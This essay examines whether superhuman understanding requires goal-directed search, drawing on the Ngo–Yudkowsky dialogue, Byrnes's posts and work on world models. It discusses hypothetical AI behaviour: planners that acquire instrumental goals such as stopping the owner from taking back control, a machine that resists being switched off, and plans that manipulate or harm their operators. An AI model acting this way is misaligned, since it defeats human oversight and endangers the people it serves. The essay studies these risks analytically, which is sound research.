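# Does superhuman understanding require goal-directed search, and is that search where the danger lies?

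## What understanding, search and goals mean here

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers disagree about whether an AI system could understand some subject, or most subjects, better than any human expert without pursuing goals in the world. Some hold that such understanding requires a process inside the system that searches for something or tries to bring something about, and that this process is what makes the system dangerous. Others hold that engineers can build systems with this understanding but without such a process.

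If understanding can come without goals, people could ask a machine that knows more biology than all biologists together for answers and use them to develop drugs, without having to deal with a superhuman agent. Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI" and the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues both depend on this being possible. If understanding requires goals, such designs will either stay weak or acquire goals their designers didn't give them.

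Three claims tend to travel together in this argument:

- Search is necessary for understanding.
- Search is the source of the danger.
- Separating understanding from search would make oversight tractable, so that people could check and correct the system with the time and knowledge they have.

Each of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Understanding might require search, but only a search for hypotheses that fit the evidence. The danger might then come from something else, and separating understanding from search wouldn't help overseers because nobody could do it. Alternatively, the danger might lie in search even though understanding doesn't require it. Oversight might still be as hard as ever, since people may be unable to tell whether a superhuman answer is right, and anyone with access to the model could add a search to it in an afternoon. Finally, separation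 might make oversight easier even if machines can understand without search and most harm comes from the people who use them. An answer that has no effect until someone reads it would still be easier to check than an action that has already happened.

### A road map, a route and a driver

A road map with travel times can explain most of the terms used here. Suppose the direct road from town A to town B takes 50 minutes. Going through C takes 20 minutes and then 25, and going through D takes 15 and then 40. The time for the direct road can be read off the map. To find the fastest route, someone has to add up the times for each one (50, 45 and 55 minutes) and pick the smallest total, because the map doesn't show which is fastest. Driving the route also requires someone who wants to be in B and has a car.

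The map is a small *world model*, a representation from which a system can predict what happens, including what would happen if someone took a given action. If the council closes the bridge between C and B, the reader crosses out that stretch and sees that the best remaining time is 50 minutes. Researchers define the term differently. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a stricter definition, under which a world model must approximate, with bounded error, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another.

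A *predictor* is a system that outputs only its estimate of what is or will be true, such as a kiosk that takes in a named route and prints the travel time in minutes. *Search* means generating candidates, scoring them against a criterion and keeping the best, as with the three totals above. *Planning* is search over sequences of actions, scored by their predicted results. A system is *goal-directed* if it chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to cause. An *agent* is a goal-directed system with the means to act on the world. In the example, the goal is the destination and the means is the car.

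Finding the fastest route is already planning in this sense, since a route is a sequence of turns. It is not yet goal-directed, because the answer is 45 minutes through C whether or not anybody drives there. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, calls the world model descriptive, because it approximates how states change, and the planner normative, because it picks actions that do well on some objective. Engineers can build many planners on top of one model, or none, and the survey's example of a world model with no planner is a weather emulator. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sees reuse as the practical benefit, since a model of how things work is still useful when the task changes.

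Much of the later disagreement depends on the idea of *amortised search*, in which a system compares options while learning and can then produce a good answer without comparing candidates at run time. For example, a taxi driver with thirty years' experience goes from A to B through C without considering other routes, because she tried them long ago. The term goes back to Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which contrasts such learned mappings with direct optimisation, where the system works out the best response to each new situation on the spot. A commenter under Millidge's post illustrates the difference with two ways to get answers from a language model that a scoring program rates highly. Engineers can train the model on the scores until its first attempt is usually good, or they can leave it unchanged, have it write many answers to each question, and keep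 the one with the highest score. Both methods use the same criterion, but the comparing happens during training in the first and at run time in the second.

### What counts as understanding

"Understanding" is the least precise term in the dispute. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists apply the word to machines, and sorts existing accounts into two main families. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation that preserves the structure of the thing understood, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do.

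They test both families on a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP. EQUATION can still come out ahead under both families, for different reasons, provided that the ability in question includes answering new questions. It represents how distance depends on time, which LOOK-UP at best contains implicitly, and only EQUATION can answer a question about a time that is missing from the table.

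That suggests a working standard that neither side of the dispute has much reason to reject. A system understands a subject to the extent that it can explain why things happen, predict the effects of an intervention, and answer questions unlike those it learned from. Chen and colleagues trace a similar idea to the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that understanding a system means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" The standard also fits the ladder that Oh adopts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung covers questions of association (what does this symptom tell me about the disease?), the middle rung covers questions of intervention (if I take aspirin, will my headache go?), and the top rung covers counterfactuals (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?).

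A system can answer familiar questions well even if its model of the world is bad. Chen and colleagues cite a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, but the street map reconstructed from its predictions contained streets that could not exist. A fair test of such a system would be to close a bridge and see whether it finds a detour, rather than to give it another thousand ordinary trips.

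Chen and colleagues discuss whether understanding also requires the right causal history or some subjective experience, and Gupta and Pruthi, in *Beyond World Models*, question whether having a world model amounts to understanding in the human sense. The dispute about goals can leave those questions open, because it concerns what people could learn from the machine's answers and what else they would get along with those answers.

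### Four places where search can happen

EQUATION meets much of this standard with no search at run time, but somebody had to find the equation first. People who disagree about whether understanding requires search may well have different searches in mind, because search can happen in at least four places.

Training a neural network is itself a search. As Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the learning algorithm moves through possible settings of the network's internal numbers and keeps changes that improve a score. The resulting network does not necessarily search. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because a person searched for a shape that would, although the cap runs no search.

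Search can also happen inside the network while it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it looks through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented within the system. TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a tree search over future states, fits this definition, while an image classifier generally doesn't. They worry that training might produce an optimiser that no designer asked for, with an objective that nobody chose. Such an optimiser is called an *inner optimiser*.

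A third place where search can happen is the *scaffold*, the ordinary program code that calls a model and decides what happens to its outputs. AutoGPT, a 2023 program that repeatedly called a language model to work through a task, is an early example. In the Go program AlphaGo, trained networks proposed and rated moves, and explicit code searched through the consequences. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system from the same system with tools and other resources attached. This distinction matters because a network can do no search even when the product built on it does.

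The people whose writings the system learned from also did some of the searching, just as surveyors measured the roads on the map and drivers discovered which ones flood. Zhu notes that the text used to train language models is full of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can teach a model both what follows from an action and which action a person would choose. Such a model learns from the results of many human searches, but also from a record of people pursuing goals, which complicates any plan to learn those results without learning to pursue goals.

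"Search is necessary" can therefore refer to several claims of very different strength. One is that training involves search. This is true of nearly every system in use, but an overseer learns little from it about what the finished network does. The contested claims are that the running system itself must search, either in its network or in its scaffold.

### From search to goals

Search and goal-directedness are also distinct. Hubinger and colleagues assume that an inner search is enough to make a system push towards some coherent objective, but they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a system has a goal, because an observer with enough ingenuity can describe anything as pursuing one, even a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

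Richens and colleagues define goals from the outside, and their result bears directly on how understanding and goals are connected. Their agent is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a state to reach, or a chain of up to n such states in order, and δ is the agent's failure rate measured against the best possible agent. They make no assumption about whether anything inside is searching. They then prove that, in a finite environment which the agent can fully observe, its choices alone reveal how that environment works. The method is to offer the agent many either-or goals and note which branch its action favours, since a competent agent will favour the likelier one. From these choices an observer can calculate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

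√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound for an even chance (P = ½) and a flawless agent is 0.1 when the agent can handle chains of 51 subgoals and 0.05 when it can handle 201. No such reconstruction is possible for agents that are good only at reaching the next state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to less general agents.

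The proof shows that a system competent at many goals must have a world model, but not that having a world model requires goals. It therefore leaves open whether a system could understand the world without pursuing any goals.

What a search is scored on matters at least as much as whether it takes place. A search for a true answer scores each candidate on how well it fits the facts, while a search for a state of the world scores each candidate on what it would bring about. Commenters on *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, a session of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), argue about whether Google Maps has a goal. One grants that it does, but only the prosaic one of setting the pixels on the screen to show the shortest route, and nothing else about the world counts toward it. Another imagines a later version that gives drivers different advice to prevent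 traffic jams and learns from where they go next. The two versions would look the same on the screen, but the later one would choose each driver's route for its effect on traffic.

One way to test whether a system is seeking outcomes is to hold the facts fixed and change only what its answer would cause. If the answer changes, the system is seeking outcomes. The test works well for a travel time or a probability. It works less well for advice because, as another commenter in the group objects, some questions have no plain true answer, and whatever picks the wording and emphasis is making choices that have effects.

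Bostrom divides advanced systems into *oracles*, which only answer questions; *tools*, which are not designed for goal-directed behaviour; and agents. The agents are either *genies*, which carry out commands, or *sovereigns*, which act on standing goals. According to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle may be either a tool or an agent that is only allowed to answer questions, so an oracle may still have goals.

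People worry about searches for outcomes because they can lead to *instrumental goals*, things such as resources or continued operation that a system seeks because they help with almost any further goal. Suppose a planner controls a car with fuel for 100 kilometres, and the owner might name any of ten towns, three of them within that range. For the other seven, every successful plan includes a stop for petrol, even though the criterion mentions only the town, because plans without the stop fail. With more kinds of action and a richer model, the planner would find more such steps, such as raising money for tolls, keeping other cars off the road, or preventing the owner from taking back the keys before arrival. That last step helps whichever town the owner names. Such steps emerge only if the model covers them, the search looks far enough ahead to include their benefits, and the criterion doesn't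 penalise them. The search that ranked three printed routes by their minutes could not have produced a plan to keep the keys from the owner, because its candidates contained only roads.

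## The case that solving hard problems takes goal-directed search

The map already showed the three routes from A to B. Someone who wants to cure a cancer has no such list, and nearly every plan anyone could write down would fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that much of the danger of advanced AI follows from this. They argue that working solutions to hard problems are rare, so anything that finds them reliably must be selecting plans by their consequences. They also argue that the machinery that selects these plans is general enough to serve other ends, and that the plans are dangerous no matter who carries them out.

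The longest statement of the argument is a transcript of two online conversations between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, moderated by Soares. Ngo, another alignment researcher, came to them more hopeful. Yudkowsky later discussed part of the argument in a chat with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and again with Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers not to credit him with one main idea, because he talks about whatever the other person is stuck on. He also kept changing "must" to "by default", because he thinks someone with enough mastery could build a mind with almost any property, even a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He doesn't expect people to have that mastery in time.

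### Forty bits of selection

Suppose one plan in 10¹² would work. Someone trying one random plan per second would need about 32,000 years on average to find one that works. Producing a working plan on the first attempt requires narrowing the field by a factor of 10¹² beforehand. A yes-or-no answer halves the field at best, so this takes log₂(10¹²) ≈ 39.9 answers, or about 40 bits of selection. A planner whose proposals work once in a thousand attempts has already supplied about 30 of those bits.

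Search is much faster when partial progress can be measured. If a plan has twelve steps with ten options each, and only one option at each step is right, a chemist who can check each step separately needs at most 120 trials. If she can only test the finished plan, she may need 10¹². Researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two clips looked more like one, so they didn't have to wait for it to do a backflip by chance. But half of a cancer cure may look no better than none. If the only test is for an expert to spend ten hours reading each plan, reading all 10¹² would take more than a billion years.

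In the dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky argues that whatever answers the questions has to track what actions lead to. Even a simple aim requires complicated behaviour in a complicated world, because the right action depends on circumstances. A working rulebook would need an entry for nearly every circumstance, which would make it too long for anyone to write or carry. A planner needs only the aim, because it can look at the situation, predict the result of each action and choose by result. Yudkowsky calls this *consequentialism*, by which he means selecting actions or thoughts by their predicted consequences, not the ethical theory of that name.

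Yudkowsky gave Alexander the example of a blender, which may be very good at blending apples without having any goal of blending them. If it spat out oranges, threw itself off the counter, broke into the fruit drawer and blended the apples it found there, and did something similar in other houses, he would start to say that it had a bit of consequentialism. It would keep reaching the same result from different starting points, which is very unlikely unless something is selecting for that result.

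### Red cars, blue cars and time machines

Yudkowsky expects machinery that finds cancer cures to be good at other things too. Hard problems break up into many subproblems, and he expects training to stumble on patterns that work for all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. In his comparison, nobody could train a system to be excellent at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones, though they might get it to refuse. His main example is people. Natural selection rewarded their ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. People can also design cars, though no part of the brain evolved for that as the visual cortex did for sight.

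This step is a guess about what training finds first, and a single species is weak evidence for it. Ngo replied that people tend to lump human abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that this bias exists, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears and would be too quick to assume that any thinking creature both sees and hears. But he thought Ngo was making the opposite mistake.

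The last step of the argument places the danger in the machine's outputs rather than in the machine itself. Yudkowsky imagines a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It has no thoughts or wishes. If its builders would otherwise switch it off, outputs that stop them lead to more paperclips, so the machine emits those. Which actions lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world, so a strong enough search will find those actions however it works internally.

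Soares summarised this as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He imagines a plan for a start-up that makes its founder rich nearly every time, in all sorts of markets. Such a plan must include ways to cope with whatever competitors do, perhaps even by analysing their psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. The plan corrects its own course towards a target, but being a good plan doesn't determine what that target is. He thinks this makes oversight awkward, because people want plans that overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect those plans.

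Whether that worry applies to a plan depends on which obstacles the plan covers. A procedure for making a drug may correct for damp reagents and a faulty thermometer without mentioning the chemist's employer. A search finds steps against people only if its model includes people and those steps help reach its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think the search for any plan big enough to matter to the world's future meets both conditions.

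### Where the selection took place

Ngo suggested that most of a cat's consequentialism happens between the part of its brain that recognises the mouse and the part that moves its paws. Yudkowsky thought it was more spread out. As far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans and compare them across different kinds of problem. In his account, when a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain, and it looks up the changed patterns next time. The patterns all help it catch mice because earlier hits and misses shaped them, and evolution shaped the way it learns. Much of this is amortised search, although he doesn't use the term.

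He similarly told Alexander that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, very probably didn't search possible futures for outcomes it preferred, but he called the training process that created it "sort of consequentialist". He said AlphaGo, which explicitly searched over moves, was more consequentialist than people are most of the time, but only about a Go board.

The 40 bits can therefore come from any of the four places where search can happen. Suppose that published laboratory research already rules out all but a million of the 10¹² plans (20 bits). A network trained on this literature proposes only the best thousand of the million (10 bits), and a scaffold runs those through a simulator and keeps the one that passes (10 more). Now suppose that another network starts with almost no knowledge of the subject and does all 40 bits of selection internally, in a single run. Both systems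 output the same plan, and the argument from rare solutions applies equally to both, so an overseer can't use it to tell which system they have.

It proves that selection happened somewhere, but not that the selection runs inside the system that gives the answer, let alone under a goal that lasts from one question to the next. The time machine illustrates this, since it has no mind. But if nobody has solved a problem, the last bits can't come from the written record, which is one reason Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks new understanding has to be sought.

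Soares argues that some of the search must continue while the work is being done, in a comment that a reader quotes under his post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Reality is large and chaotic, he writes, so nobody can write out a full plan in advance for something like a course of biological experiments. What to try next depends on each result, and with only two possible results per experiment, forty experiments give 2⁴⁰ branches, or about 10¹². A plan of manageable size therefore has to include the step "work out what to do next", and somebody or something must carry out that step. That could be a biologist who goes back to a question-answering machine after every experiment. Soares counts this loop of person and machine as a consequentialist plan too, insofar as it works, but a person who decides each step can also stop the loop.

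### Ngo's reply

Ngo agrees that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult. But he finds it plausible that AIs will become far better than people at understanding the world, especially at scientific theory and explanation, while they are still weak at pursuing outcomes in it. By agency he means, roughly, large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

Ngo argues that people have both understanding and agency because of how they evolved. Their ancestors had to spend their days surviving instead of solving maths problems, and they lived in groups that rewarded seeking power. The genome carries little of what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which made people better at new tasks and also more agentic. Evolution did very little to fit brains for science, so Ngo concludes that an AI with Einstein's ability at science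 should be much easier to build than one with a comparable ability to take over the world. A network that learns by predicting or answering questions has none of this history. GPT-3, the large language model of 2020, could already do a range of reasoning tasks but was barely agentic. Ngo added that he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning (RL) in complex environments before they could reason.

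He also thinks training can leave an AI without some abilities or knowledge. An AI scientist trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days might be superb at finding patterns in data but unable to keep track of its work after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. It might not know that it was an AI. Yudkowsky replied that models can exceed such limits. As he recalled, a language model trained with a window of about 380 word-pieces had gone on to work with about 4,000. He thought GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that making such models bigger wouldn't by itself produce general intelligence. Soares likewise expected systems to change in kind once they could make deep plans, though he admitted that GPT had already surprised him. This forecast is difficult to check early, because any capable and harmless model can be taken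 as one from before the change.

Ngo's best example is a planner that is given a situation and a goal and writes a plan for people to read. It has to reason about consequences, but it doesn't choose what to write in order to achieve anything, so in his terms it isn't itself a consequentialist. Yudkowsky granted that this is a coherent thing to want to build and that it would be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training on planning problems would produce it, just as natural selection for having offspring didn't produce people who care only about having offspring. He also thought it would be one line of code away from the dangerous kind of system, since a user could simply enter the real world as the situation.

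Yudkowsky argued that people are no safer when they carry out a superintelligence's plan themselves, for example by reading its DNA sequences for nanomachines and retyping them into an email to the laboratory. He asked what criterion the system uses to select the plans people see. If the criterion is their approval, the system is searching for words that will lead them to approve, so it is steering its readers. Choosing what to tell someone is an action, and what the reader does next is one of its results. If the criterion is success, the system steers the world through the plan as soon as people follow it.

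Ngo asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its thinking on the problem and only 1% on manipulating whoever carries out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if a system can design nanomachines, spending 1% of its thinking on how to kill the operators is lethal. Ngo also suggested letting the system output only a short outline, but Yudkowsky thought the danger depended on how hard the plan was to find, however short the outline. The instruction "go save the world", for example, is safe because finding it took no work.

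Yudkowsky is right that having a human read a plan doesn't make it safe, but his two criteria lead to different systems. If only the readers' reactions changed, a system that seeks approval would write a different plan, while one that ranks plans by how well they would work if carried out would write the same one. The second system's plan might still kill whoever followed it, but it would do nothing if nobody used it. Yudkowsky would say it is no great comfort that this system doesn't try to get its plan used, since he locates the danger in the structure of planning. The difference still matters to an overseer, who would have to check the second system's plan but restrain the first system as an opponent.

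### Prediction and steering

The 2025 book divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, and *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of its online supplement, explains why. Good predictors converge because there is one world to check them against and essentially one good way to score them. Suppose trainers reward a system in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. For an event with an 80% chance, an answer of 100% earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer of 80% earns only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Such a reward trains the system to be overconfident. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes the problem. The honest 80% then earns −0.50 on average, against −0.54 for 90% and −0.53 for 70%, and an answer of 100% gets an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen.

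Skill at steering toward outcomes doesn't determine which outcomes are sought, since two equally skilled generals can want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says roughly that anything pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as though it had probabilistic beliefs and a *utility function*, a measure of how much it values each outcome. Evidence can correct the beliefs, but the utility function can be anything. More data and computing power will therefore tend to correct an AI's mistaken predictions without correcting its goals.

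Yudkowsky and Soares don't think building pure predictors would work, because they believe good prediction takes steering. Physicists who want to predict new phenomena, for example, have to design experiments, and may find halfway through building the apparatus that they need stronger magnets. Yudkowsky and Soares count even choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, as steering. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the same supplement, adds that training for prediction alone would probably still produce internal parts that steer the system's attention, and that one way to predict well is to make the predictions come true.

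*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in *Reason* magazine, objects that the need for experiments only shows that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still can't control the weather. People can also do the experiments and give the system the results. Yudkowsky himself had told Ngo that an AI that only analyses observations it didn't cause, such as data from a particle collider that others built and ran, might be less dangerous than one doing active science. But he doubted that anyone could save the world with such an AI.

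The point about attention is harder to dismiss, because it applies even to a machine that runs no experiments. But a system that directs its thoughts to predict better is steering towards accuracy, the only goal the supplement expects good minds to share. To conclude that such a system is dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares need their earlier premise that the machinery for directing thought is general and that training may leave it aimed at something other than accuracy. A system that makes its own predictions come true, by contrast, is already steering the world, though it has reason to do so only where announcing a prediction can change the outcome it will be scored on.

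### Problems cut off from the world

Yudkowsky conceded the most on mathematics. He told Ngo that mathematicians pursue goals all the time, since they prove one result to reach another, and that an artificial mathematician would need some outer search to direct it, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero. That search might be powerful without ever being applied to the system itself. He therefore thought it plausibly much easier to build a machine that was superhuman at formal proofs without being agentic. If a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would switch to that research at once. Ngo, however, had in mind a machine that understands mathematics more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky doubted that anything could understand mathematics that deeply and remain so narrow, because people prove theorems with the same faculties they use to make handaxes and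 deal with each other.

If mathematics may be an exception, we need to know which other tasks are exceptions. If we replace "cure cancer" in the argument with "beat a grandmaster at chess", the conclusion is false, since chess programs search hard and have never tried to seize anything outside the game. If we replace it with "take over the galaxy", the conclusion looks sound. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and solving alignment fall somewhere in between. Danger may grow with how hard a problem is and how entangled it is with the world, so the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, might be safe to hand over while the company is not. We would still need to know how hard or entangled a problem must be before it becomes dangerous. The danger of a task depends on how agentic the *first* system able to do it will be. A highly agentic AI might win at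 chess by seizing computers and removing its rivals, but it would misbehave on almost any task, so this possibility doesn't help separate dangerous tasks from safe ones.

*IABIED: Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review of the book, quotes a MIRI paper's argument that AIs need a certain level of goal-directedness to do "the tasks we are considering". The reviewer finds the reasoning coherent but has quite different intuitions about which tasks people need AI to do, and concedes that neither side can offer much more than competing analogies.

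The argument looks stronger if the amount of consequentialism needed depends on the problem. Multiplying large numbers takes none. Fixing a sink takes enough to keep working until the water runs. A long proof may take months of planning which thoughts to pursue, with almost no effect on the physical world, whereas exploring space means trading off a large part of the world's resources over decades. On this view, an AI needs to plan only as far ahead as its problems require, so one that solves only short, self-contained problems doesn't need long plans. It might still form them, because training may find a general method for solving problems more easily than one confined to the task, and a system that is good at inferring where its data come from may infer that people are setting the questions. But training also works against this by continually adjusting the network to perform well on the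 problems it actually gets, and thinking about anything else reduces performance.

Even if a task requires something like wanting, the AI doesn't have to want what its trainers asked for. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares gives the example of early humans, who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Together, these wants led to many descendants, until people invented birth control.

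Katja Grace, who works on the risks of advanced AI, objected in 2022 that "goal-directed" covers several different things, and that a reason to expect one of them may be no reason to expect another. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" broadly. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering towards certain outcomes and adapting when things change. *The Road to Wanting* gives amoebas and thermostats as the simplest examples of such behaviour. Unlike a thermostat, Ngo's planner compares the consequences of different actions, but it stops once it has answered. A system would resist its owner only if it still had a goal after answering, and the rarity of good plans is not by itself a reason to expect such a goal.

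## The case that new understanding has to be sought

In 2019 Steven Byrnes thought a machine might learn to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. His post *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* describes a system that learns only by guessing hidden parts of texts and videos from the parts it can see. To guess the next frames of a video of a falling rock, it has to learn that rocks stop when they reach the ground. Byrnes hoped that enough of this training would let the system answer people's questions, and he argued that under certain constraints it wouldn't plan to bring about results in the world.

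By 2021 he had changed his mind. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* he wrote that prediction alone probably wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can learn to do whatever people can. He thought its builders would probably also need reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens outputs that were followed by reward. His argument is about how a mind comes to understand something new, so it applies even to a machine that nobody asks for a plan.

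### Choosing what to think about

Byrnes had left open in 2019 how a system without goals would decide which details deserve attention. People's goals direct their learning, so an entomologist and a botanist can look at the same picture of a garden and learn quite different things from it, while Byrnes, by his own account, zones out and learns nothing. He also wondered whether the understanding of a system without goals could keep getting richer forever, or would stop improving once the system had deeply understood its first 300,000 journal articles.

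*My AGI Threat Model* (2021) describes a design directed by rewards. It has a world model, a planner and a *value function*, which is a learned estimate of how much reward tends to follow from a situation or an idea. For example, someone who has just learned the trick of differentiating both sides of an equation doesn't yet know when it helps. As she tries it on various problems, its value rises in the contexts where it was useful. Value also spreads to subproblems. If a better microscope is valuable and the planner notices that it requires a smaller laser, the smaller laser becomes valuable too.

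The argument that new understanding has to be sought starts from the premise that thinking is a series of choices about what to attend to and what to try next, and that most of the available choices lead nowhere. A mind learns to choose well only if thoughts that succeed become more likely, which requires some standard of success. A system that discovers something nobody knew can't have copied these choices from anyone, so it must have been trying to find out.

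Suppose a proof needs four intermediate results, each building on the one before, and a mathematician can't tell whether her choices are useful until the proof is finished. If one candidate in 100 is useful at each step and she chooses at random, she succeeds on average once in 100⁴ = 10⁸ attempts. If she has learned to pick a useful candidate one time in five, she succeeds once in 5⁴ = 625. At ten minutes per attempt, a success takes about 1,900 years with random choice and about 104 hours with what she has learned.

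She can't have learned this judgement from her own successes alone, because the first one would have taken 1,900 years. But suppose she has read enough of other people's proofs that one in ten of the candidates she picks is useful. She then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, or about every 69 days, and learns from each success which choices to favour. The reading doesn't require rewards. A predictor could learn from published proofs how likely each candidate is to appear in a finished proof, and a few lines of code could pick the most likely one. But it can't learn from published proofs to favour kinds of lemma that no mathematician has used. In a new field, somebody has to make the attempts that the predictor learns from.

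This is the strongest part of the argument, and it is narrower than the claim that all understanding requires trying. *reinforcement learning agency and taste* makes a similar distinction. It attributes progress to a learned internal evaluator, exploration that should improve the evaluator faster than its errors compound, and how much later training can still change the system. It identifies agency as the key factor for long-term research taste, in which models have progressed more slowly than in theorem proving and coding.

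Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a mathematical account of how to choose what to think about. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision, minus what is lost by taking the time to do it. Suppose the 45-minute road through C floods on one trip in ten, and the trip then takes 95 minutes. It averages 50 minutes, the same as the direct road. If the driver first uses a tide table to work out whether the road through C will flood, she can take it nine times in ten and the direct road otherwise, for an average of 45.5 minutes. The calculation saves 4.5 minutes on average, so she should do it if it takes one minute but not if it takes five.

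The calculation's value comes entirely from the trip. For a system that only has to state a probability, a thought's value would depend on how much it is likely to improve the answer's accuracy. Russell and Wefald's scheme directs thinking equally well in both cases. It supports Byrnes's view that a good thinker has to direct its thoughts, but leaves open what the thinker directs them towards.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) examines why training on rewards would ever teach a system to think, given that a thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the system. In the paper's theoretical model, a thought lets the system switch to a better rule for choosing actions, one it already contains, before it acts. Whether training favours thinking therefore depends heavily on what the system could do at the start. For example, rewards have something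 to strengthen if one in ten of a mathematician's lemmas is useful at the start, but almost nothing if only one in 100 is.

### How far imitation goes

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Byrnes starts, as Yudkowsky does, from the rarity of outputs that work. He thinks that in practice only consequentialism or imitation can explain an AI that finds them reliably. In imitation, engineers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do that. Byrnes thinks language models do their impressive work this way, rather than by pursuing goals.

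According to *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), people do not imitate in this way. When a language model learns from text that the next letter is "a", it acquires a tendency to write "a" there, so it copies without wanting anything. Watching someone skateboard does not by itself give a person a tendency to skateboard. She may take it up if she admires the skater or avoid it if she despises him, but she copies only when she wants to.

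Byrnes estimates that 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with figures he calls somewhat made up. A network might produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before training and 0.1% after *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict human text. Further training on ratings might raise this to 1%, and RL on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Measured in bits of selection, pretraining supplies 156 of the 164, or 95%. But most of those 156 bits presumably go into writing mathematics instead of gibberish. The last eight raise the success rate from 0.1% to 30%, and for an unsolved problem those may be the bits that matter. So even if the guesses are right, counting bits is a poor way to find out where new ideas come from.

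He expects imitation to reach a limit because people have gone far beyond anything they could have copied. With the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa, they invented language, science and industry. To consider whether language models could do the same, he imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks they couldn't hold centuries of new, interlinked concepts in the text they are working on, so the new knowledge would have to go into their *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That would require some way of choosing which ideas to keep.

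If the models kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. If each new result had a 99% chance of being right and built on all the earlier ones, a chain of 100 results would have a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a chain of 500 would have a 0.7% chance. Byrnes concludes that the box needs some ground truth to test ideas against. He says this amounts to an objective, and that what the models learned from people would be diluted over the centuries until the objective determined everything.

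A commenter under the post objects that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate how they learn and invent, so models that made no progress in the box would be bad imitators. Byrnes replies that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but not the change in between. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 students would learn category theory and all the usual misunderstandings, but not how to make sense of a field that doesn't exist yet.

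The commenter also wonders whether people who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes thinks they obviously couldn't. He imagines asking people from a century before linear algebra to invent it in one-hour shifts, passing notes to their successors. In his view, nobody would get far enough to add anything, because becoming familiar with matrices, eigenvectors and the rest takes more than an hour, however good the notes.

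These arguments concern the learning methods of early 2026, and experiments on models trained with RL are directly relevant to them. Byrnes has also made his forecast hard to refute. He predicts that either language models remain imitators and some other design reaches superintelligence, or somebody modifies them to draw on consequentialism. If a language model invented a new field after enough RL, he could count it as modified. The forecast would fail only if a system got that far without such training, or with it but without becoming ruthless.

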